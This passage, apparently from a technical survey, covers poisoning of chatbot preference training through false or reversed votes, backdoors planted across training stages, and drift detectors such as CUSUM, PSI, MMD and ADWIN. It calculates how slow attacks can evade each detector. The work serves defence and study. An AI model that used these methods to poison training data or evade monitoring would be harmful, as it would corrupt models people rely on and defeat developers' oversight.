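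For one recorded choice, let $\Delta = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected answer, and let $h$ be the gap between their implied rewards, as before. The normalizing term is the same for both answers and drops out, so the gradient of $h$ is $\beta\Delta$ whatever the current weights are. The gradient of the loss on an honest record is therefore

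$$-\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,\Delta.$$

If an attacker reverses the label, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(-h)$ and its gradient becomes $+\beta\,\sigma(h)\,\Delta$. The reversal has changed the gradient by

$$\beta\,[\sigma(h)+\sigma(-h)]\,\Delta = \beta\Delta,$$

because $\sigma(h)$ and $\sigma(-h)$ always add up to 1. Suppose the model ranks the pair correctly by a gap of 2. The honest vote was pulling with a strength of only 0.12, and the reversed vote pulls the other way with 0.88. If the model was undecided, the two strengths are 0.5 and 0.5. The total change is 1 in both cases.

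In this simplified model, the effect of a reversed vote does not depend on what the model has already learned, so the effects of many reversals add up. If the developer weights all votes equally, 100 reversals in one month have the same effect on the final loss as ten a month for ten months. A discount on older votes, as in NS-DPO, multiplies the shift from each reversal by the vote's remaining weight. At $\gamma = 0.95$ per period, 100 reversals spread evenly over ten periods have the combined weight of about 80 new ones, so an attacker loses only about a fifth of the effect by spreading them out.

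A full language model also adjusts its features during training. Yang, Xu and Lai show that a similar formula still holds at any moment, but the size and direction of the shift depend on the current parameters. The same reversal can therefore have a different effect in January than in June, so fast and slow attacks are no longer exactly equivalent.

The additive formula also gives a minimum number of reversals. Training can end at the attacker's target only if the gradient there is zero, so the reversals must cancel the gradient $g^\dagger$ that honest votes produce at that point. Since no feature difference is longer than 2, the attacker needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ reversals.

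How many are enough depends on whether the shifts point in similar directions. Let $B$ be the length of the largest shift, and let $\mu$ be the greatest similarity between any two shifts, measured as the absolute cosine of the angle between them. No attack with $K$ reversals can hit the target exactly if

$$\lVert g^\dagger\rVert^2 > B^2\,[K + \mu K(K-1)].$$

For 100 reversals, this limits the total shift to 10 times the largest single shift when the shifts are unrelated ($\mu = 0$), about 46 times when $\mu = 0.2$, and 100 times when they all point the same way. An attacker who concentrates on similar prompts and similar answers can therefore cause a much larger shift with the same number of votes. Passing this test doesn't mean that an attack exists, and finding the smallest successful set of reversals is computationally hard in general.

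Yang, Xu and Lai tested two search algorithms on a public dataset, Stanford Human Preferences. In the test that used both, each algorithm found the seven reversals the researchers had planted among 50 comparisons. After retraining with these reversals, the model was about 19 times as far from the honestly trained model as from the target. This confirms the mathematics, but the researchers chose a target they knew was reachable, and seven votes in 50 is a large share. The attacker could also reverse anyone's vote, which a person with a thumbs button cannot do.

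### Adding false records, and whether DPO is safer

An attacker who can only add records cannot reverse the preferences in the honest ones, and so has to outweigh them. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many added records bring a model within a chosen distance of a target. They assume the attacker knows everything about the learner and can construct a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. Under these assumptions, an attacker can succeed against a learner with a separate reward model by adding one preference pair many times.

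Yang, Xu and Lai prove an upper bound on how many additions to a preference dataset an attack requires. For both RLHF and DPO, this bound grows in proportion to the size of the existing dataset. They describe it as the number an attacker needs, but a better attack might succeed with fewer.

The paper's lower bound applies to DPO. If $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the parameters of the target and the reference model, $\bar n$ is the number of existing records and $\epsilon'$ is the tolerated error, the attacker needs at least

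$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\left(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\right)^2-\bar n$$

additions, apart from rounding. Here $\lambda$ is the strength of an extra penalty that keeps the parameters close to those of the reference model. The constant 0.28 comes from the logistic function. A false record pulls less and less as the model comes to rank the pair the attacker's way, which limits how much of the penalty each record can offset.

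From these bounds, Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to RLHF, the further the target lies from the reference model. The conclusion relies heavily on the penalty term, which standard DPO lacks. With $\lambda = 0$, the lower bound falls below zero and is uninformative. A large honest dataset can also make the bound uninformative. With $\lambda = 1$ and 10,000 existing records, it is informative only if the distance between the two sets of parameters exceeds about 53. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the target must be distant or the dataset small, but argue that attackers usually want a very different model.

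DPO has tended to be the easier target in backdoor experiments. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found it more vulnerable than PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for training against a reward model. In the paper's own tests, reversing 2% of the preference pairs planted a reliable backdoor through DPO, while reversing 5% of the pairs used to train a reward model had almost no effect by itself.

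The experiments and the theorem don't strictly contradict each other. The theorem compares attackers who can design ideal records and whose targets are learners that reach the exact optimum, whereas the experiments reversed randomly selected pairs and stopped training after a limited number of steps. A developer who chose DPO because of the theorem would still be taking a risk, because the attacks researchers have carried out are more like those in the experiments.

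### What ordinary votes can do

The study by Hillel and colleagues comes closest to the situation of a user who has only a chat window and a thumbs button. In their method, described in the first section, the attacker makes the model choose at random between a true and a false statement and rewards it for choosing the false one. They ran most of their tests on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B.

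Given such requests, Qwen produced the falsehood 47% of the time and Zephyr 68%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 did so 43% of the time, which suggests that larger models can also follow the instruction. However, Hillel and colleagues did not train GPT-5 on the resulting votes.

The standard training set contained 2,000 records, 10% from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback. Most runs used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes instead of pairs of responses. The attacker tried to make the model treat an invented animal as real, repeat false financial news, or write code that skips a standard security check on an internet connection. For comparison, the researchers also tested a privileged attacker who could write false records directly into the dataset.

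The researchers measured success with two tests. In one, the model chose between a sound and a poisoned answer. In the other, it wrote its own answer to an open-ended question.

| Attack | Poisoned choice between two answers | Poisoned answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged access, invented animal | 97% | 93% |
| Ordinary votes, invented animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | Failed at the standard size |
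| Ordinary votes, false financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Failed at the standard size |
| Ordinary votes, insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| Ordinary votes, invented animal, with DPO | 11% | 5% |

The gap between the two kinds of access is largest for open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. An attacker who could edit the dataset made the model describe the invented animal as real in 93% of its answers, while one who could only vote mostly failed, even with up to 5,000 records and up to 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, 16% of the answers contained the falsehood.

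In the two-answer tests, a model that picked at random would choose the poisoned answer half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% therefore means that the model went from rejecting the invented animal to showing no preference, on average. The 65% result, from a version in which the attacker also included the target question in the prompt, is better evidence that the votes taught the model something false.

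Insecure code was the exception, and the unwanted pattern appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already write than contradict what it has learned. If they are right, attacks through votes are more likely to change how a model writes than what it states as fact. A gradual attacker might do best to target choices that honest users seldom examine, such as a default setting in a program.

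The researchers describe the DPO result as comparable to the KTO result, but 11% is much less than 51% or 65%. The attack had some effect under both methods. The comparison includes only one DPO configuration, so it is hard to say whether DPO resists this attack or the settings happened to suit KTO.

None of the attacks noticeably reduced general ability. When the attacker had privileged access, for example, the model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, was 63.2% before training and 62.9% after. A developer who checked only such scores before releasing the model would not notice the attack.

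Commercial chatbots may also have safeguards that Hillel and colleagues could not test. For example, a developer might notice 200 nearly identical requests to choose at random, although the researchers found that varying the wording did not weaken the attack.

### Number or share

Hillel and colleagues also varied the number of honest records. In the financial-news test, adding 100 poisoned votes to 10,000 honest records, about 1% of the data, still raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% before training to 73% after. They concluded that the attack's success depends mainly on the absolute number of poisoned votes.

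*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about backdoors. It argues that researchers should count poisoned examples instead of calculating their share of the data, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

This result seems to conflict with the formulas in the last section, where an attacker's long-run influence depended on their share $\nu$. Hillel and colleagues offer an explanation that resolves most of the conflict. The poisoned votes all push in one direction, while the honest votes are about other topics and push in unrelated directions, so they don't cancel the attack. As with the rarely discussed medicine in the last section, the attacker's share of votes on the targeted topic can be far larger than their share of the whole dataset. Hillel and colleagues diluted the poisoned votes with general feedback,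 so they did not test whether honest votes on the same question would weaken the attack.

A fixed vote requirement helps a gradual attacker if old false votes keep their influence. The attacker could spread a hundred votes over 50 weeks, at two a week, and the product's growth would not raise the requirement if new users mostly discussed something else. But with a ten-week sliding window, only about 20 of the 100 would be in the training set at any time.

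### Attacks during learning

In the attacks described so far, the attacker prepares all the poison before a single training run. If the developer updates the model repeatedly, an attacker can look at each new version before deciding what to do next. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calls this dynamic poisoning. The paper is mainly about guarantees against such attackers, but it cites earlier studies in which they could do significantly more damage than attackers who had to choose all their poison in advance.

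Kloft and Laskov's attacker already adapted to the detector, placing each new point as far towards the target as the detector's current state allowed. Someone voting on a chatbot's answers could adapt by testing whether the latest model repeats the falsehood and moving on to another topic once it does. They could also adjust their prompts, because each retraining may change how often the model produces the answer they want to reward.

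*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, simulates an attack on preference learning without using a language model. An agent on an 11-by-11 grid learns which moves are best from simulated people, who compare its moves with a reference move. Moving right has the highest true reward, 0.8, and moving down has the lowest, 0.2. The attacker wants the agent to always move down.

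The attacker does not change comparisons about moving down. For every other move, the attacker replaces the result with one drawn as if that move had no reward. This makes down look like the best move, so the agent learns to choose it nearly all the time. The agent then tries other moves less often, which leaves the attacker fewer results to falsify. The number of attacks therefore grew more slowly than the number of moves the agent made.

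This attack becomes easier over time because the learner's own behaviour reduces the honest evidence against it. A chatbot could have a similar weakness. If it stopped giving a certain answer, users could no longer vote for that answer.

However, the assumptions strongly favour the attacker, who can intercept and replace any comparison, whereas a user can only add votes. The learner also needs more feedback than real people could supply. With the paper's settings, its formula calls for roughly 28 billion comparisons, before multiplying by a constant factor, each time the learner queries a move.

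The timing is also the reverse of gradual poisoning as defined here. Falsification is heaviest early, while the agent is still exploring, and then declines.

### Poison spread over stages of training

Sanderson and colleagues come closest to spreading poison over time in a language model. They divided the poison between stages of training, which developers normally carry out one after another, but they did not retrain the model repeatedly on new votes.

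In supervised fine-tuning, the first of these stages, the model imitates example answers. The researchers used 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. They altered some of the refusals so that a harmless-looking trigger phrase produced a harmful answer. In the second stage, they trained the model on preference pairs, some of which rewarded harmful answers when the same phrase appeared. They then measured how often the final model answered harmful test requests containing the trigger.

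Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, or about 90 records, gave a success rate above 90% after the first stage. Honest preference training then reduced it to nearly zero. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the combinations with DPO gave these results:

| Refusal examples poisoned in the first stage | Preference pairs poisoned in the second stage | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
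| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues emphasize that splitting a poisoning budget of 1.5% between refusal examples and preference pairs worked better than using it all on preference pairs. The difference between 92.8% and 100% is modest, and the two attacks did not use the same number of records, because the percentages refer to different datasets and half a percent of the refusal examples is only about 22. The more important result for repeated training is that honest preference training hid the first-stage poison without removing all of its influence, so a small amount of poison in the next stage could still build on it.

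With PPO, the two stages depended on each other more strongly. Poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect. When the researchers poisoned both, the larger models developed the backdoor, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model did not. Testing each stage separately would have suggested that the larger models were safe too.

Sanderson and colleagues found that clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO training weakened the original backdoor too much for the later poison to revive it. Poison introduced during DPO persisted into PPO better. When two independent attackers used different triggers and a prompt contained both, the later poison dominated. These results fit the general concern about recent data, but the stages differ in training method as well as timing, so recency may not be the cause.

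### Whether honest training removes old poison

Evidence from other kinds of training is mixed on whether the effects of poisoning persist. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) points to cases where poison from instruction tuning lost its effect during later preference training, as appeared to happen in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. Souly and colleagues suggest that continued clean training may eventually remove backdoors in some settings.

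*Thought-Transfer* (2026) found the opposite with poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples for three passes, then on clean examples for three more. The attack still worked, whether they used only new clean data or mixed it with the original dataset. The paper suggests that the model had learned the planted reasoning as a concept rather than as a superficial association.

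Neither outcome transfers directly to votes. Clean training on unrelated topics may leave a planted behaviour intact, while honest votes against that behaviour could reverse it. A useful test of persistence would therefore have to specify the subject and amount of the later honest data. Otherwise, a developer might assume that because a behaviour had disappeared, its cause had too.

### From one batch to many

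The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* listed gradual poisoning over several learning cycles as a subject for future research. None of the experiments described here repeatedly retrained a language model on new votes with a little poison in each batch. Whether a single large attack predicts the result of gradual poisoning depends on how the developer retrains.

| Method of retraining | What a one-off attack implies about a gradual one |
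|---|---|
| Start again from the same model, using all past records equally | The same records should have the same effect, however long the attacker took to add them |
| Start again from the same model, but discount or discard old records | The effect should depend on how much weight the false records retain at the time of training |
| Continue from the latest model, using only the newest batch | Very little, because earlier effects may build up, fade or remain hidden |

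Training data don't normally carry dates, so in the first case a dataset with 200 false votes from one day is the same as one with 200 identical votes spread over ten months. The one-off experiments are therefore also evidence about gradual attacks on a developer who works this way. They indicate that a few hundred votes can change some behaviours in a small model.

But if an attacker can only vote, a slow attack may produce different preference records from a fast one, because the model writes the answers and changes with every retraining. Once the model is slightly more likely to repeat a falsehood, the attacker has more chances to reward that falsehood. More honest users also see it, and they may vote against it. A one-off experiment does not include either effect.

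The third case is the most uncertain because small doses may have no effect on their own. Hillel and colleagues got false answers to open questions about the invented animal only with very large amounts of poison. Twenty false votes a month might leave each new model unchanged, or they might produce a small shift that the next batch adds to. The formula for reversed votes supports steady accumulation, but only in a log-linear model and only while the old votes stay in the training set. Sanderson and colleagues found that an early dose can have no visible effect and still help a later one.

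An experiment with existing small models could settle much of this. Researchers would retrain a model ten times, each time on a fresh batch of honest votes. They would run three such series with the same total number of false votes, added all in the last batch, evenly across the batches, or in slowly rising amounts. A fourth series without false votes would show how much the model drifts anyway. They would repeat the comparison for each retraining method, let the simulated attacker respond to every new version, and then continue for several honest rounds to see how much of the effect of the false votes remains.

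## Measuring drift against a baseline

Gradual poisoning is hard to notice when a developer compares each batch of feedback only with the one before it. The amount of false feedback that can stay hidden therefore depends on what the developer measures and the baseline they use.

### What to compare

No single measurement covers every part of the feedback distribution.

| Quantity | What can change it | What it can miss |
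|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for one kind of answer | New voters, prompts, answers or judgments | Changes in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Scores from a reward model that stays the same | New prompts or answers | Any change in how people vote |
| Mix of prompts | New users or new interests | A change in judgments on the same prompts |
| Agreement on anchor items, which are fixed prompts and answers that people judge again at intervals | New judges, or new judgments from the same judges | Anything that happens on other prompts |

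*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to track the distribution of reward scores after release, along with rejection rates and answers that score unusually high but have weak independent support. It also recommends versioning everything that affects the reward, including prompts, thresholds and scaling. Developers need this record to compare new scores with a baseline, because a retrained reward model can score the same answers differently. For that comparison, they have to keep the old reward model and score the new answers with it.

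An old reward model can also help interpret votes. Suppose it predicts that the longer answer in comparison $i$ wins with probability $p_i$, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the person picks that answer and 0 otherwise. The average of $v_i - p_i$ measures how far the votes depart from the prediction. If a new version of the chatbot writes better long answers, $p_i$ rises too, so the average need not change. This correction works only if the old reward model scores the new kind of answer accurately.

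*An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) separates detectors that track a model's errors, and so need correct labels, from those that compare only the inputs. Correct labels are expensive in most applications. Votes on a chatbot are cheaper, but an attacker can cast them, so when the old model's errors rise, either the model or the votes could be wrong.

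The developer also has to decide how finely to divide the data. Suppose a product collects 100,000 comparisons a week, and 2,000 of them concern one topic. An attack that moves the topic's result by 2.25 points moves the overall result by only 0.045 points, less than a third of the overall result's standard error. Monitoring each topic separately makes the attack easier to see, but every added topic is another source of false alarms.

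### Fixed, moving and per-user baselines

A fixed baseline is a reference distribution that the developer records once and keeps, such as the votes from the first three months after launch. A moving baseline is one that the developer regularly replaces with recent data, such as last week's votes. False votes in a fixed baseline become part of what counts as normal, so the developer should take that baseline from a period or a group of people it has reason to trust.

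*Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems* (2025) applied both kinds of baseline to preference data, though the data were records of users' interactions with products, not votes on answers. The researchers divided the records into consecutive blocks and trained a simple classifier to tell two blocks apart. They measured its success by the AUC, the chance that it rates a random record from the later block as more likely to be late than a random record from the earlier one. Their drift score is

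$$\delta = 2(\text{AUC} - 0.5),$$

which is 0 if the blocks are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. The third block after the first scored 0.240 against its predecessor and 0.342 against the first block. The fourth scored 0.457 against the first, an AUC of about 0.73. Comparing only neighbouring blocks would have hidden much of the accumulated change. The paper interprets the rise as a change in preferences, but the classifier could also have separated the blocks because they contained different users or products.

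A per-user baseline compares each person with their own past, so the arrival of new users can't change the result. But one person supplies very few votes. Someone who votes five times a week casts 65 votes in three months. If they choose the longer answer half the time, the difference between two such periods has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. They would need to cast 200 votes in each period, which takes 40 weeks, for a 10-point change to be twice its standard error. Most users vote much less. At the rate Han and colleagues reported for Meta's hearts, about one per thousand messages, a person who receives 20 messages a day would give about seven hearts a year.

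Contractors supply more labels per person. Each of the 2,571 people who labelled the CIFAR-10H photographs gave 200 labels, enough for Mou and colleagues to compare the two halves of a session. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 people's accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first half and the second. These 18 included the nine mentioned earlier who had passed the attention checks. If everyone had labelled with average accuracy throughout, chance would have produced only one or two such declines.

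Even comparing the average accuracy of a session's two halves can miss a lapse. One annotator's accuracy fell to about 15% around images 100 to 120 and then recovered. If the lapse had started ten images earlier, it would have been split about evenly between the two halves, and their averages would have been nearly equal. The researchers also plotted running averages over 20 images, which would still have shown the lapse.

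A new account has no history, so a per-user baseline is of little use against an attacker who opens new accounts. It is better suited to detecting a contractor who becomes careless or an established account that someone else has taken over.

### Comparing two batches

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits a single continuous quantity, such as reward scores. For any value $x$, let $F_n(x)$ be the fraction of $n$ old scores at or below $x$, and $G_m(x)$ the same fraction for $m$ new scores. The test uses the largest gap between these two curves:

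$$D = \sup_x |F_n(x) - G_m(x)|.$$

If nothing has changed and the batches are large, $D$ exceeds $1.36\sqrt{(n+m)/(nm)}$ about 5% of the time. For two batches of 2,000 scores each, this limit is 0.043. If the scores follow a bell curve and all rise by the same amount, a rise of about 0.11 standard deviations reaches the limit. The test also detects changes that leave the average the same, as when a new model gives both more excellent answers and more terrible ones. A developer who applied the 5% limit every week would get a false alarm about every 20 weeks.

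For votes, which have only two possible values, $D$ is the difference between two percentages. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes KSWIN, a detector that applies the test to an older and a more recent window of a model's errors. Both windows slide forward, so the baseline moves.

The population stability index (PSI) compares how records are distributed over categories, which makes it suitable for the mix of prompts. Lenders use it to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people for whom they built a credit-scoring model. If category $j$ has a share $q_j$ in the baseline and $P_j$ now, the index is

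$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j} (P_j - q_j)\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}.$$

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) quotes a common rule of thumb that a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of measures for medical data, puts the upper threshold at 0.2. If a two-way vote starts at 50%, the share must move by more than 15 points for the index to reach 0.1, however many votes there are.

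The rule can also signal a change when nothing has changed. With 20 topics and only 100 prompts in each period, random variation alone produces an average index of roughly 0.38, which would count as a substantial change. If a topic appears in only one of the two periods, the index is infinite. *A critical review* also cites Yurdakul and Naranjo, who showed that a rescaled version of the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution when nothing has changed, and who recommend setting the limit from that distribution. For two batches of 2,000 votes, the 5% limit is then about 0.004, and a shift of about 3 percentage points reaches it.

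The rule of thumb can miss poisoning, as in the earlier attack that added ten false votes a week about the rarely discussed medicine. The topic's share of all votes rose from 1% to 5.7%, but the index for "this medicine" against "everything else" is only 0.08. Under the rule, this would count as no substantial change, although weekly votes on the topic had risen sixfold.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole records, including the text. A developer first converts each record into a list of numbers and chooses a kernel $\kappa(x,y)$, a function that measures how similar two records are. If $X$ and $X'$ are random records from the old batch and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the new one, then

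$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[\kappa(X,X')] - 2E[\kappa(X,Y)] + E[\kappa(Y,Y')].$$

The MMD between two batches is zero if records from different batches are, on average, as similar as records from the same batch. With a characteristic kernel, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Compress Then Test* (2023) notes that a test using such a kernel can therefore distinguish any two distributions if it has enough data.

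Suppose people prefer the short answer 60% of the time on cooking questions and 40% of the time on travel questions, and these percentages then swap. If both topics get equal numbers of votes, the overall preference stays at 50% and the mix of prompts doesn't change. Separate tests on votes and on prompts would miss the swap, but MMD on the combined records could detect it.

MMD depends heavily on the kernel. If the kernel ignores the text and is 1 for two identical votes and 0 otherwise, MMD² is $2(p-q)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the old and new shares of one answer. The commonly used Gaussian kernel has a width that determines how close two records must be to count as similar. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes the usual width, the median distance between all pairs of records. The standard test compares every record with every other, so ten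 times as much data takes about a hundred times as much computation.

### Adding up small deviations

These tests decide about two batches at a time, so they can miss a deviation that is too small to notice in any one week but persists for many. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds such deviations up. Let $z_t$ be the number of standard errors by which week $t$ lies above the baseline. The running total starts at zero and follows the rule

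$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k).$$

An alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting $k$ each week makes the total tend downward while nothing has changed. The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset a later rise. To detect a fall, the developer keeps a second total in the other direction.

As Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains, the best $k$ for detecting a sudden shift of $\delta$ standard errors is $\delta/2$. Setting $k = 0.5$ therefore suits a shift of one standard error. Bourazas also gives an approximation, due to Siegmund, for the average time between false alarms:

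$$\frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2}.$$

With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the average time to a false alarm is about 940 weeks, or 18 years. Watching for both rises and falls halves that to nine years. A developer monitoring 100 topics in both directions would get a false alarm about every five weeks. Replacing $k$ with $k - \delta$ in the formula gives the average delay in detecting a sudden shift of $\delta$, which is about 10 weeks for a shift of one standard error.

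Raising the limit $h$ makes false alarms much rarer and detection only a little slower. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit because of the downward pull on the total. Raising $h$ from 5 to 6 increases that time from about 940 weeks to about 2,570.

CUSUM has strong theoretical support, though not for exactly this problem. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, notes that for a given time between false alarms, no method has the shortest expected delay regardless of when the change starts. Lorden therefore judged methods by their worst-case delay. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), he showed that CUSUM approaches the best possible worst-case delay as false alarms become rarer, and Moustakides later proved an exact version. Both results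 assume a sudden change to a known new distribution, but a gradual attacker changes the distribution a little every week.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses its own reference period. It keeps a window $W$ of recent values, such as votes coded as 0 and 1, and repeatedly looks for a point that divides them into an older and a newer part with different averages. If the parts contain $n_0$ and $n_1$ values, the difference has to exceed

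$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1},$$

where $|W|$ is the number of values in the window and $\delta$ now sets the risk of a false alarm. A smaller $\delta$ means fewer false alarms and later detection. While ADWIN finds no difference, the window grows, so small changes become easier to detect. Once it finds one, it discards the older part.

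Discarding the old data helps a learner follow honest change but is dangerous under attack. ADWIN may detect the poisoning correctly and then discard the honest votes, leaving the poisoned ones as the new reference. A developer can avoid this by using ADWIN only as an alarm and keeping the old data.

### A quarter of a point a week

Suppose a topic receives 2,000 comparisons a week, honest opinion is evenly split, and an attacker raises the share of votes for one answer by 0.25 percentage points every week. Each false vote takes the place of an honest vote that had an even chance of going the same way, so the attacker needs 10 false votes in the first week, 20 in the second, and so on.

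The standard error is 1.12 points for one week's result and 1.58 points for the difference between two weeks. The expected difference between neighbouring weeks is therefore only 0.16 standard errors, however long the attack lasts. If the developer sets an alarm at three standard errors, the attack raises the chance of an alarm in any week from 0.13% to about 0.22%. After 100 weeks, the share has reached 75% and half of the votes are false, but the chance that the weekly comparison has triggered at least one alarm is only about 20%, compared with 13% without an attack.

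A fixed baseline of 50% shows the growing difference. The expected deviation in week $t$ is $0.25t/1.12 = 0.22t$ standard errors, which first exceeds three in week 14. CUSUM exceeds its limit sooner. The table leaves out random variation and uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

| Week | Share of votes | Standard errors above 50% | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% | 0.22 | 0 |
| 2 | 50.50% | 0.45 | 0 |
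| 3 | 50.75% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 51.00% | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 51.25% | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 51.50% | 1.34 | 2.02 |
| 7 | 51.75% | 1.57 | 3.09 |
| 8 | 52.00% | 1.79 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 52.25% | 2.01 | 5.89 |

By week 9, the attacker has cast 450 false votes. The shift is only 2.25 points, but a model trained on that week's votes alone would give the attacker's answer 71% of the time, under the idealized assumptions used for the short and long answers, including $\beta = 0.1$. Early detection therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is unaffected.

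The same calculation gives very different results for the other methods. For ADWIN, the example assumes 20 honest weeks before the attack and $\delta = 0.01$.

| Method | Week in which the expected value passes the limit | Shift by then |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the previous week, limit of three standard errors | Never | Unlimited |
| CUSUM against 50% | 9 | 2.25 points |
| Comparison with 50%, limit of three standard errors | 14 | 3.5 points |
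| ADWIN | 15 | 3.75 points |
| PSI against 50%, rule-of-thumb limit of 0.1 | 63 | 15.75 points |

Random variation can push a week's result past three standard errors early, so the simple comparison with 50% raises its first alarm after about 10 weeks on average, not 14. For CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and a slightly higher limit of 5.62, the manual of a control-chart package from the R Project reprints average delays of 14.7 weeks for a rise of 0.1 standard errors a week and 5.5 weeks for a rise of 0.5. Interpolating to 0.22 gives about nine weeks, so CUSUM is only slightly faster than the simple comparison at this rate of drift.

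The example also assumes the developer knows the baseline exactly. If they estimate it from ten weeks of votes, their estimate is typically off by about 0.35 points, or 0.32 weekly standard errors. CUSUM adds this error to its total every week. An estimate that is too low by this amount cuts the average time between false alarms from about 940 weeks to about 95, while one that is too high delays real alarms.

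Votes from the same person are also not independent. If each of 400 users casts five identical votes, the 2,000 votes carry no more information than 400, and the standard error is 2.5 points instead of 1.12. Weeks can also resemble one another, for example when a news story affects people's judgments for a month. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM designed to give one false alarm in 200 periods gives one in 38 when neighbouring periods have a correlation of 0.5. Measuring the variation between real weeks in a trusted period is safer than relying on the formula for independent votes.

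### Total shift and speed

Against a fixed baseline, an attacker who slows down takes longer to detect but doesn't gain influence. For each attack, multiplying the average delay in the R manual by the attack's speed gives the shift that has accumulated when CUSUM raises an alarm. This version of CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 1,730 weeks.

| Rise per week, with 2,000 comparisons | Average weeks until the alarm | Shift by then |
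|---|---|---|
| 0.56 points | 5.5 | 3.1 points |
| 0.11 points | 14.7 | 1.6 points |
| 0.056 points | 21.6 | 1.2 points |
| 0.011 points | 61.8 | 0.7 points |

The slowest attack runs for more than a year before the alarm, on average, but by then it has moved the result by less than a point. CUSUM has a clearer advantage at this speed, because a simple comparison of each week with 50% would take about 92 weeks on average to detect the attack. A fixed baseline therefore limits the total shift that can stay hidden for long, though not to zero. An attacker who stops at 0.28 points, a quarter of a standard error, can expect to stay hidden for almost three years with $h = 5$.

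A moving baseline mainly limits how fast an attacker can shift the result. Suppose the developer compares each week with the average of the previous 12. The baseline votes are 6.5 weeks older on average, so an attack of 0.25 points a week produces a constant difference of about 1.6 points, or 1.4 standard errors. With the alarm set at three standard errors, chance pushes the difference over the limit in about 5% of weeks, and the developer will probably notice the attack within several months. If the attacker slows to 0.05 points a week, the difference shrinks to 0.28 standard errors, and an alarm occurs only about once in 300 weeks. In that time, the attacker could shift the result by 15 points. CUSUM with a fixed baseline would detect the same attack after about 23 weeks, when the result had shifted by 1.2 points.

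Adding up the differences between neighbouring weeks doesn't avoid the problem. The middle weeks cancel out, leaving the latest week minus the first, which is a comparison with a fixed baseline of one week of votes. CUSUM would also subtract $k = 0.5$ from a weekly difference of 0.16, so its total would keep returning to zero.

A fixed baseline protects topics with few votes much less. With 20 comparisons a week instead of 2,000, the weekly standard error is 11 points, and the original attack of 0.25 points a week would take about 36 weeks to set off CUSUM. By then, the result would have shifted by 9 points. Pooling similar topics reduces the noise, but it also dilutes the shift caused by an attack on just one of them.

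### When the baseline is out of date

Honest votes will also move away from a fixed baseline, and may never return, if users change their minds, different people start voting, or a new model writes different answers. In the example of the short and long answers, the honest result fell from 65% to 45%. CUSUM would raise an alarm even if no one had cast a false vote, and after the first few alarms the developer might start ignoring them.

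Updating the baseline stops the alarms, but it also means that later drift is measured from a point the attacker may already have shifted. If the developer replaces the baseline every three months, an attacker who moves the result by one point in each period will usually escape detection by CUSUM and will have moved it four points after a year. If the developer updates the baseline automatically whenever an alarm sounds, even the effects of a detected attack become part of the new baseline.

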